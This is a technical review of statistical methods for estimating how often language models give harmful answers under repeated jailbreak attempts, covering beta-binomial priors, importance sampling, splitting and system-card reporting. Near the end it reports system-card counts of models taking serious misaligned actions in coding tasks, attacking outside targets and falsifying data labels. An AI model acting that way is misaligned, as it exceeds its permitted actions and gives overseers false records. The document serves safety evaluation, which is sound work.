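Across models and benchmarks, the beta-binomial forecasts were closer to the full records than those of two older methods, and for some models their MSE was more than ten times smaller. One older method fits a straight line to the logarithms of the risk and the number of attempts. It performed worst and often predicted success on more than 100% of the problems. The other sorts the observed shares into bins and fits a Beta distribution to the bins. It consistently underestimated the risk for large numbers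 of attempts.

Kazdan and colleagues also used the results so far to choose which problem to try next, focusing on those with the fewest successes. The beta-binomial fit remains valid because this choice depends only on answers already seen, so it adds no factor to the likelihood that depends on the unknown rates.

The plain share, x/n, is less robust because it is unbiased only when the number of attempts does not depend on the answers. If an evaluator tries a prompt until the first harmful answer and the true rate is 10%, the recorded share of harmful answers averages about 26%. A red team with a limited budget will often want to decide when to stop based on the answers it gets.

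Using early results to allocate attempts across prompts helps less when harms are rare. If early attempts produce no harmful answers on nearly every prompt, the evaluator has little basis for choosing among them. Kazdan and colleagues found large gains when a few problems were much harder than the rest, but little or none when most were hard, which in safety evaluations means that most prompts rarely draw a harmful answer. Longjohn and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from a related scheme on their refusal data.

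The clearest figures on harmful answers come from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Their method, SABER, also fits a beta-binomial model. They used 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with twelve combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they forecast the share of requests that would draw at least one harmful answer in 1,000 attempts.

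SABER's preferred forecast starts from the risk already observed over n attempts and extends it:

risk over k attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − risk over n attempts) × (n/k)^a

The exponent a is again s·m, the number of imaginary harmful answers in the fitted prior. In one of the twelve combinations, about 63% of requests drew a harmful answer within 100 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts was 74.3%, and the true figure was 75.2%. The forecast corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15, which means that ten times as many attempts reduce the share of requests with no harmful answer by only 30%, from 37% to about 26%.

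Over all twelve combinations, SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the plug-in rule. With only 80 of the 159 requests, SABER's average error was 2.1 points, and with 40 it was 2.9.

SABER's forecasts were good, but they usually underestimated the risk. They were below the true figure in nine of the twelve combinations and above it in two, and the largest error was an underestimate of 6 points. Switching judges changed the true figure by about 4 points on average, more than twice SABER's average error. For one model under one attack, the true risk over 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other.

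The true risks over 1,000 attempts ranged from 72% to 100%. The experiment shows that an evaluator can forecast how a common failure becomes nearly universal, but it provides no direct evidence about failures that remain uncommon after 1,000 attempts.

Tironi and colleagues asked when a fitted prior is better than the unbiased formula. They used records of 80 attempts per question from models answering mathematics and science questions, and fitted a mixture of up to four Beta distributions. They used a standard statistical criterion to choose the number of distributions, which was just one in 95% of the fits. The table gives the average absolute errors for estimates of pass@k in percentage points.

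| Questions | Number per benchmark | Unbiased formula, k within the sample | Beta mixture, k within the sample | Plug-in rule, k beyond the sample | Beta mixture, k beyond the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics competitions | 30 | 0.88 | 1.72 | 4.89 | 2.91 |
| Five later mathematics competitions | 30–53 | 0.68 | 1.68 | 3.70 | 2.79 |
| Graduate-level questions, mostly science | 3,600 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 7.18 | 0.70 |

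When the evaluator had made at least k attempts per question, the unbiased formula was about twice as accurate as the mixture. With fewer than k attempts, the formula is undefined, and the mixture outperformed the plug-in rule on every set. Tironi and colleagues therefore recommend the unbiased formula when there are at least k attempts and the mixture otherwise.

The comparison within the sample slightly favours the unbiased formula, because the reference is the same formula applied to all 80 attempts, including those in the sample. The formula's error is therefore always zero when the sample contains all 80 attempts. But the formula also did better with 60 attempts and k = 60, where the mixture's errors were 1.5 to 2 times as large.

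The last column also shows how much the number of questions matters. A fitted prior describes how rates vary between questions, and 30 questions are too few to estimate that variation well. With five attempts at each of 30 questions, the 95% intervals contained the reference value for all twenty models tested but were 25 to 30 percentage points wide. Many red-team categories contain about 30 prompts.

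### Prompts that never fail

A Beta distribution can place many prompts' harmful-answer rates near zero, but none at exactly zero. This hardly matters over a few attempts, but it can dominate the forecast over thousands, because a prompt with even a tiny nonzero rate eventually produces a harmful answer.

Kazdan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a benchmark in which attempts succeed 30% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half. As the number of attempts grows, the share of problems with at least one success approaches 50%. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance would predict 98% over 1,000 attempts. In their simulation, spreading the attempts evenly gave forecasts that were too high and improved slowly, because there was too little data to tell impossible problems from hard ones. Concentrating the attempts on the problems with the fewest successes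 brought the forecast quickly to the true value. This method relies on taking attempts away from easy problems, and a red-team set has few of those when nearly every prompt has yet to produce a harmful output. More generally, they show that when every problem has some chance of success, the forecast converges to the value implied by the best-fitting Beta distribution, which may be wrong.

Another remedy is to use a prior that gives some probability to a rate of exactly zero. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2026) compared several priors on three programming benchmarks and found such a prior particularly informative where many success rates were close to zero. Many of a well-trained model's harmful-output rates may also be close to zero. But a model can be incapable of solving a programming problem, while it is much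 harder to know that it will never answer a given harmful request. An evaluator who uses this prior assumes that some prompts never produce harmful outputs, and that assumption largely determines the forecast for prompts that have produced none so far.

### How rare the measured harms were

Only some of these experiments measured harm at all, and none had a reliable record of harms much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

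| Study | What it measured | Reference for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | Accuracy by topic | All the questions in each benchmark |
| Tironi and colleagues | Accuracy in mathematics and science | 80 attempts per question |
| Verine and colleagues | Success at programming tasks | Programming benchmarks |
| Longjohn and colleagues | Refusals of 100 harmful requests | None for the real answers |
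| Feng and colleagues | Harmful answers to 159 requests | Risk over 1,000 attempts, between 72% and 100% |
| Kazdan and colleagues | Harmful answers on AdvBench, plus mathematics and programming | 10,000 attempts per prompt |

Accuracy experiments provide evidence about the arithmetic of pooling, which is the same whether success means a correct answer or a harmful one. They provide much less evidence about whether a Beta distribution describes harmful-output rates. Fogliato and colleagues included Toxigen, a benchmark about hate speech, but they measured how accurately models answered its questions, not how often the models produced hateful text.

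The AdvBench records come closest to rare harms. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 attempts cannot measure a rate below about 1 in 10,000, which sets a hard limit on how far they can test their forecasts. A prompt with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts about 90% of the time, yet it would have a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100,000 attempts. They note that the companies with the largest models need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the study used.

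### One clean record, several forecasts

All the forecasts in these experiments are averages over a benchmark, where errors on individual prompts can cancel. The rate for a single prompt with no harmful outputs in its samples is harder to estimate, because the samples provide little information and the estimate depends mostly on the prior.

Suppose a prompt has drawn no harmful answers in 100 attempts. The table compares three priors, each with a mean harmful-output rate of 1%. The last one assumes that 90% of prompts have a rate of exactly zero and that the rates of the rest follow a Beta distribution with a mean of 10% and a strength of 10.

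| Prior | Next attempt | At least one in 100 more | At least one in 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1%, strength 100 | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| Mean 1%, strength 10 | 0.09% | 6% | 21% |
| 90% of prompts at exactly zero | 0.008% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The forecasts over 1,000 attempts range from less than 1% to 83%, although the three priors have the same mean and the data are identical. The plug-in estimate would be 0%.

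The weaker prior gives a much lower risk because its mean of 1% comes from a few prompts with high rates and a great many with rates near zero. At a strength of 10, about half of all prompts have rates below 1 in 10,000 even before the test, compared with only 1% at a strength of 100. A clean sample of 100 rules out most of the high rates, so under the weaker prior the remaining prompts are mostly very safe.

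Putting the shrunken estimate into the at-least-one formula would overstate the risk, whereas the plug-in rule understates it. The estimates of 0.5% and 0.09% would give risks of 99% and 60%, instead of 83% and 21%. To calculate the risk over repeated attempts, an evaluator has to average it over the whole distribution of possible rates, so a report that gives only a shrunken rate is not enough.

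Testing many prompts helps to choose between these priors. Under the prior with strength 100, about 50% of prompts should produce no harmful outputs in 100 attempts, compared with 78% under the prior with strength 10 and 91% under the prior with the lump at zero. An evaluator with a hundred prompts could usually tell which prior is closest if each prompt had many attempts.

With one attempt per prompt, the data could not distinguish a benchmark where every prompt has a 1% rate of harmful answers from one where 1% of prompts always draw a harmful answer and the rest never do. Both would produce about one harmful answer per hundred prompts. Over 1,000 attempts per prompt, almost every prompt in the first benchmark would draw at least one harmful answer, but only 1% of those in the second would. Tironi and colleagues describe the general limit using moments, which are the averages of p, p²,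 p³ and so on over the prompts, where p is a prompt's rate of harmful answers. With n attempts per prompt, we can estimate only the first n moments from the counts, but the risk over k attempts depends on the first k. When k is larger than n, the remaining moments have to come from the assumed shape of the prior.

Even a good fit therefore does not determine the forecast for very rare harms. If the supposedly safe prompts in the prior with the lump have a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of zero, the expected share of prompts that are clean (no harmful outputs) after 100 attempts falls only from 91% to 90%. A test of 100 prompts could not detect that difference. But the forecast chance that a clean prompt produces at least one harmful output in the next 1,000 attempts rises from 0.8% to about 10%.

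By the rule of three, an evaluator who counts harmful answers to one prompt would need about 30,000 attempts without any to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. Forecasts based on extreme-value theory are meant to require fewer attempts. They extrapolate from the probabilities a model assigns to harmful answers, so those answers don't have to appear in the sample.

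## Experiments on harmful outputs too rare to sample directly

Counting harmful answers uses only the judge's labels, but a language model also assigns a probability to every answer it gives. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it computes for all possible next tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. An evaluator who can read these probabilities can sample from a different source, where harmful answers are common, and then correct for the difference.

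### Importance sampling and how it fails

Importance sampling draws answers from a substitute distribution, called the proposal, and gives each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the tested model / probability under the proposal

The estimated rate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of answers sampled. If the tested model gives a harmful answer with probability P and the proposal gives it with probability Q, the answer turns up with frequency Q and has weight P/Q, so it contributes P on average. Adding these contributions over all harmful answers gives the tested model's harmful-output rate, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can.

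Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer 0.01% of the time, and the proposal gives it half the time. That answer's weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 50 of 100 answers from the proposal will be harmful, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.01%, with a typical error of a tenth of that. Direct sampling would need about a million answers to be as accurate.

Now suppose there are two possible harmful answers. The model gives answer A 0.001% of the time and answer B 0.009% of the time, so the total rate is still 0.01%. The proposal gives A half the time but B only once in a million. A then has a weight of 0.00002, and B has a weight of 90. In 9,999 of 10,000 tests, a sample of 100 answers does not include B, and the estimate is about 0.001%, a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining test, B appears once and the estimate is 90%. The average over all the tests is exactly right:

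0.001% + (1/10,000) × 90% = 0.01%

An evaluator who ran this test a few times would get similar figures near 0.001% and have no sign that anything was missing. If the proposal missed A as well, the estimate would nearly always be zero, which the always-zero rule gives without any sampling. This proposal is also less accurate than direct sampling, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points for 100 answers, against 0.1.

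Capping the weights at 1 prevents the absurd 90% estimate and reduces the mean squared error by a factor of about 4,500, though always reporting 0% would reduce it further. The capped estimate averages 0.0011%, about a ninth of the true rate. A cap can only lower an estimate, so it is a form of shrinkage toward zero, and it removes the part of the rate that comes from outputs the proposal already rarely sampled.

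### A benchmark with known rates

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several estimators on events whose rates they could measure by brute force. They used very small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one, two or four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random token strings, such as Python code, Spanish text or hexadecimal digits. As a harmless stand-in for a harmful output, they used the rare event that a chosen token became the model's top prediction for the next token.

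The reference rates came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. The experiments used up to 256 target tokens per kind, selected from those with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimator could use only about 65,000 model calls. At a rate of one in a million, a direct sample of that size contains no examples of the target token about 94% of the time.

Two of the estimators used importance sampling. One treated each position in the input separately and raised the probability of tokens that tended to push the model toward the target. The other took a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that gave the target a high score. Both report zero unless they find at least one input that triggers the target.

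The other two estimators extrapolated from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before making a prediction. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, which I call recombination, split each input's final activations into two parts and joined the first part from one input to the second part from another. About 65,000 inputs give 4.3 billion pairs, and the estimate is the share of pairs that would produce the target.

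Recombination is unbiased only if the two parts are independent. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more inputs, it improved but levelled off before matching importance sampling, so the remaining error came from assuming independence. They remain interested in such methods because searching for a trigger can be hopeless even when the probability is easy to work out. If a model output a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input with a given hash, but treating the hash as random would give the right probability.

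Because squared error favours any estimate near zero when rates are this small, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true rate p and an estimate T, it is

p/T − ln(p/T) − 1

This score depends only on the ratio of the two rates. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.40, one ten times too low scores 6.70, and an estimate of zero scores infinity.

Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted all of them before scoring. They replaced each estimate T with aT^c + b and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss, using the true rates of the other tokens. The table gives the average losses after this adjustment.

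| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombination | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Under this loss, the best constant estimate is the average true rate, so the first row represents complete shrinkage to the group mean. Wu and Hilton treat it as the performance of direct sampling, which provides almost no other information at this budget. The best result for the four-layer model is 1.48, the same loss as if every estimate were 11 times too high or every estimate were 3.8 times too low. That is a real improvement on the constant, but the estimates are still rough.

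The adjustment also favours importance sampling, because it replaces every zero with a positive value, b, that comes from known rates an evaluator of a real model would not have. The adjusted estimates are also no longer unbiased. They are more like the calibrated estimates of earlier sections, with a prior taken from the true rates.

### Zero estimates and asymmetric loss

The 2026 paper *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu, repeats this benchmark without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero. To score them anyway, Parulekar and Liu designed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

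p^(α − 2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to T

The integral runs from the true rate to the estimate and adds up each point's distance from the true rate. A larger α gives more weight to points near zero, which penalizes underestimates more heavily. The factor in front puts rates of different sizes on a common scale, and the small constant ε keeps the loss finite when T is zero. Setting α to 2 and ε to zero gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

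The next table ignores ε and shows how α changes the cost of a tenfold error.

| α | Estimate 10 times too high | Estimate 10 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error relative to the rate) | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.405 | 40.5 |

The first row explains much of the always-zero rule's success. Squared error penalizes a tenfold overestimate 100 times as much as a tenfold underestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods, about 2 for overseeing a product's safety, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks.

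They also propose an estimator, GA-AMLS, which uses a general technique called splitting to express a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, randomly changes the copies without letting any fall below the cutoff, and repeats. If reaching the target takes 20 rounds, the estimate is 0.4^20, or about 1 in 90 million.

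Here are the average losses of the four estimators on the benchmark, where lower is better.

| Estimator | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |
| Recombination | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

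Importance sampling had beaten recombination in Wu and Hilton's test, but it does far worse without the adjustment. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had worsened recombination's results. An estimator that is unbiased in theory comes last here because its estimates are so often zero.

The other reversal is between splitting and recombination. Splitting's estimates were centred closer to the true rates, while recombination's were mostly too high. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input type, but at α = 2, recombination had the lower loss in all 24. The two comparisons used the same estimates and differed only in the relative penalty for underestimates.

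A short calculation shows why a higher α favours higher estimates. An evaluator who is unsure of p should choose the T with the smallest expected loss. Ignoring ε and setting the derivative to zero gives

T = average of p^(α − 1) / average of p^(α − 2)

where both averages run over the evaluator's beliefs about p. Suppose those beliefs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one in a million, with a standard deviation of a factor of three. The best report is then 0.16 per million at α = 0, 1 per million at α = 1.5, 1.8 at α = 2 and 6.1 at α = 3. The evidence is identical in each case.

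At α = 2, the formula reduces to the average of p, so the best report is the calibrated one. It lies above the centre of the evaluator's beliefs because the higher possibilities contribute most to the average. Above α = 2, the best report is higher than the calibrated estimate, so an evaluator who considers underestimates worse has reason to report a figure on the high side rather than shrink it toward zero. Parulekar and Liu correctly note that reporting the true rate minimizes their loss at every α, but the choice of α matters because the evaluator doesn't know the true rate.

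Recombination's upward bias is still a poor safety margin because nobody chose its size. The bias came from a false independence assumption and was largest for the rarest tokens. Recombination also produced some bad underestimates despite this bias, with a loss of about 14,600 at α = 2 on hexadecimal inputs to the two-layer model. An evaluator who wants a margin can openly add one to a less biased estimate.

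Splitting would give unbiased estimates if the activations followed the distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to them, but the fit is only approximate. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousand times too low with a fitted normal distribution, but none were that low with a much heavier-tailed one.

The reference rates are uncertain too. A rate of one in a billion is estimated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs, so its standard error is about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable rates, splitting no longer consistently performed best at α = 1.5. But errors of about 48% are small compared with the thousandfold underestimates that an α of 2 penalizes heavily.

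### Using a less safe version of the model

On real language models, the main difficulty is finding a proposal that gives harmful answers often but in the tested model's own style. Angell and colleagues made one by weakening the tested model's internal tendency to refuse. They sampled 1,000 answers from the altered model for each of their 313 harmful requests. The weighted estimates generally agreed with the shares of harmful answers in 10,000 direct samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

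The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, with 20 innocuous questions for each. Its advantage over direct sampling was greatest where the behaviour was rarest.

The estimate is unbiased for the rate at which the judge labels the tested model's answers harmful, so it includes the judge's mistakes. The accuracy of a single estimate also depends on the assumption that the altered model gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the tested model. An altered model that complies readily may rarely produce the reluctant, partial answers that a safer model sometimes gives when it fails.

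Angell and colleagues' formula does not cap the weights, but two features of the proposal limit them without adding bias. The researchers can mix the tested model's token probabilities into those of the altered model, and they can switch back to the tested model after a set number of tokens. If the tested model has a 50% share of the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 2, and switching after 20 tokens keeps the weight of a whole answer below 2^20, or about a million. A single answer with a weight near that limit could still ruin an estimate, so they also used a tenth of the requests to search for settings that kept the variance low.

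In the comparison with direct sampling, Angell and colleagues left out requests that drew no harmful answers in 10,000 samples, which removed most requests with rates well below 1 in 10,000. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 is included only if it draws a harmful answer in those 10,000 samples. Its measured rate is then at least ten times too high, so a correct estimate would look like a serious underestimate.

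Some of the estimates are too low to check by direct sampling. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion. This could be right, but a proposal that missed the most likely harmful answer would give a similar figure. When another language model reworded the request, the estimate rose to 0.15% for Phi-4 and from zero to 14% for Qwen2.5-7B.

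These rewordings were the worst of 25, so the selection bias that made the best of ten models look better than it was may also exaggerate these increases. Angell and colleagues therefore sampled the tested models directly on the worst rewordings. In 100 attempts per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4. Most of the effect was evidently real, so a precise rate for one wording is of little use in predicting the rate for another.

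Evaluators can also use a less safe version of the tested model without importance weights. They blend the two models' token scores in varying proportions, measure the harmful-output rate for blends where harm is common, and extrapolate to the tested model alone. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the logarithm of the rate followed a roughly straight line once the rate was below 50%.

The test of this extrapolation used requests that had drawn no harmful answers in 100 attempts. The task was to separate requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts from those that drew none. Extrapolation did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But the task tests only the ranking of requests, so estimates that were all ten times too low would have done equally well.

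This method has no weights to cap, but its estimate is still not unbiased, because it assumes the line stays straight where nobody has measured it. In the earlier example, a less safe model that readily gave answer A but almost never gave answer B would produce a trend leading to A's rate of 0.001%, a tenth of the true total.

### Splitting without a less safe model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to answers while the tested model is still writing them. Suppose the model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and the evaluator judges from the model's activations that two of them may turn harmful. The evaluator puts those two in one group and the other 98 in another, then continues 50 copies from each group. The group of two keeps its total weight of 0.02, so each of its 50 copies has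 a weight of 0.0004. Each copy from the other group has a weight of 0.0196. If five copies from the group of two end up harmful and no others do, the estimated rate of harmful answers is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 0.2%.

This estimate is exactly unbiased no matter how the evaluator forms the groups, because copying and discarding leave each partial answer's average weight unchanged. Every token comes from the tested model, so no proposal distribution can leave out a kind of harm. The same answers can also give an unbiased estimate for a new definition of harm, whereas a proposal tuned to the old definition may miss outputs that meet the new one.

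The variance still depends on the grouping. Liu and colleagues show that it is lower when answers in the same group have similar chances of ending up harmful. If the activations mislead the evaluator and a harmful answer comes from the group of 98, that one answer adds 1.96 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate would usually be too low and occasionally much too high, as with a bad proposal. However, no weight can exceed 1, because the weights always add up to 1.

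All these methods need access to the model's internals or its token probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting using only prompts and answers. A fixed formula turns random numbers into 40-token prompts. The method keeps the 10% of prompts with the most extreme answers, slightly changes the random numbers that produced those prompts, and repeats.

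These experiments measured runaway length and repetition, not harmful content. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, 33.5% of the prompts reached after three rounds of selection drew at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 0.03%, from 3,700 answers. For GPT-5.4, the estimated rate was 1.3%, from 1,900 answers.

The average of five runs fell within the 95% interval in all four checks against direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only within the range of those checks, and they warn that the rates describe their artificial prompts, not ordinary use. Generating the prompts with a different small model changed one estimate from 54.5% to 0.93%.

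Applying the method to harmful content would be harder because splitting needs a score that rises gradually toward the event, as length does. If a judge scores nearly every refusal as zero, there is no basis for choosing the top tenth. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias their estimates, and a harm score would produce many ties.

### From tested queries to a deployment

Knowing the exact harmful-output rate of every tested query would still not give the rates for queries that users send later. If a share F of queries have rates at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − F^n. For example, if 1 query in 10,000 has a rate above 1%, a deployment of 100,000 queries is almost certain to include at least one such query, but a test of 1,000 queries would include none about 90% of the time.

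*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts rare queries that produce harmful outputs, using the prompts with the highest rates of harmful output in a small test set. The method relies on extreme-value theory, which describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow with the sample's size. It fits only the upper tail of the rates, whereas beta-binomial forecasts fit one curve to the rates of all the prompts. It can use rates far too small to have produced a harmful answer in the test, provided the evaluator can compute them.

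The forecast depends heavily on the shape of that tail. Suppose that 1% of 1,000 tested queries have rates above 1 in 100,000, and that each tenfold increase in the threshold leaves a tenth as many queries. The highest rate among a million queries would then be about 10%. If only a twentieth remained after each tenfold increase, the highest rate would be about 1.2%. These cases would be hard to distinguish using the test, because it would include on average one query with a rate above 1 in 10,000 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

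Jones and colleagues suggest improving their method by testing the fit of each tail, checking whether the test set captures that tail, and adding uncertainty estimates. They also hope past queries will resemble future ones, which is least likely when users are looking for new jailbreaks. A developer could reduce this problem by tracking the highest rate during deployment and updating the forecast as queries arrive.

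Angell and colleagues point out that Jones and colleagues used the probability of a specific hand-written answer as a proxy for the harmful-output rate in their forecast, because sampling took too much compute. One wording can never be more probable than all harmful answers together, so the proxy understates each query's risk, possibly by a lot.

Angell and colleagues replaced the proxy with their importance-sampling estimates and tried a simpler forecast. They took 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, used 30% of them to estimate the distribution of rates, and predicted the highest rate among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the unseen queries were rewordings from the same collection and only about twice as numerous as those used for estimation. Their method also uses the observed distribution directly, so it assigns zero probability to any rate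 above the highest one observed.

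## Harmful-output rates as developers and evaluators report them

The system cards (safety reports) that accompany new models use much simpler arithmetic than the methods above. The 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic give most harmful-output figures as simple proportions, sometimes with a margin of error and occasionally with the underlying counts.

### Shares, margins and missing denominators

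Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports how often the model responded to clearly harmful requests without helping with the harm. Fable 5.1 did so 94.67% of the time (± 0.73%) with no system prompt and 99.53% (± 0.08%) on claude.ai. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The section with these results does not give the number of prompts or explain the margins.

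A reader can try to work backwards. If the margins were ordinary 95% margins for independent answers, the sample size would be

n = 1.96² × share × (1 − share) / margin²

This gives about 3,600 answers for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt and 28,000 with one. It gives 53,000 for the older Opus 5, which scored 96.34% (± 0.16%) without a system prompt. These results come from the same evaluation, so either the number of answers varied widely or the margins also reflect something else, such as related prompts.

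The margins are least useful for the best scores. On single-turn child-safety requests, Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%), a range that extends past 100%, and Opus 5 scored 100% with no margin. Anthropic does state the size of one multi-turn test, which covers influence operations such as networks of fake citizens and uses 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If a model behaved well in all 160 conversations, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.9%, assuming the conversations were independent. If the scenario alone decided the outcome, there would be only 16 independent trials, and the bound would be 17%.

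OpenAI reports 95% confidence intervals with its refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Its main safety scores come from conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI does not shrink any of these figures toward a group average or an earlier model's rate.

Exact counts used to be rarer. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact denominator. Even exact counts can leave the rate unclear. In Kaur's example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer that the evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the evaluators sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers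 were harmful, so the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

### What the published counts allow

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives counts for several rare behaviours, including counts from two outside evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The table adds the Jeffreys estimate and a 95% interval to each count, both calculated on the assumption that the runs are independent.

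| Behaviour and model | Count | Plain share | Jeffreys estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misaligned actions in coding tasks, Astra | 34 of 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.064% | 0.04%–0.09% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 of 54,218 | 0.135% | 0.136% | 0.11%–0.17% |
| Attacks on outside targets, instructions silent on internet use, Astra | 60 of 499 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 9%–15% |
| The same, internet use explicitly forbidden, Astra | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.05%–1.4% |
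| Falsified data labels, Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.10%–0.27% |
| The same, GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 100 | 36% | 36% | 27%–46% |

The choice between the plain share and the Jeffreys estimate hardly matters for any of these figures. The two differ most for the count of 2 in 500, by a tenth of a percentage point, but the interval there is more than one point wide. A clearer instruction about internet use had a far larger effect, lowering the observed rate by a factor of 30.

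The counts in the first two rows support OpenAI's claim that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. Both models attempted the same tasks. If they were equally likely to receive a flag, a gap of 39 would arise by chance in less than one in a thousand comparisons. The absolute rates are less certain because they depend on the monitor that assigned the flags.

Apollo's large sample also affected the result. At a rate of 0.17%, a test of 100 runs, the number Apollo used for Sol, would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified labels, which would have been reported as 0%. Even with 10,000 runs, though, the estimate applies to only one simulated research task and can't be used to predict how the model would behave in a different one.

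Neither Astra nor Sol received a flag at the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks are independent, zero flags in 54,218 tasks puts an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of such flags.

### Forecasts compared with real use

The best evidence on whether a pre-release rate predicts the rate in real use comes from OpenAI's traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. A separate model labelled those answers, and the share with a given fault was the forecast. After the release, they labelled real conversations with the new model in the same way.

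The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across that release and two earlier ones, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91.

Williams and colleagues also use a shrunken estimate, converting counts to rates with the Jeffreys prior to avoid forecasts of exactly zero. They report errors as ratios, and a ratio to zero is infinite. Their formal tests take the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the observed count. If the forecast is zero, any harmful answer has probability zero, which has no finite logarithm.

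When counts are very low, the choice of prior affects how accurate the forecast looks. Suppose the simulation finds no harmful answers and an equally large sample of real traffic contains three. The forecast is too low by a factor of seven with the Jeffreys prior (3.5 against 0.5) and by a factor of four with the uniform prior (4 against 1).

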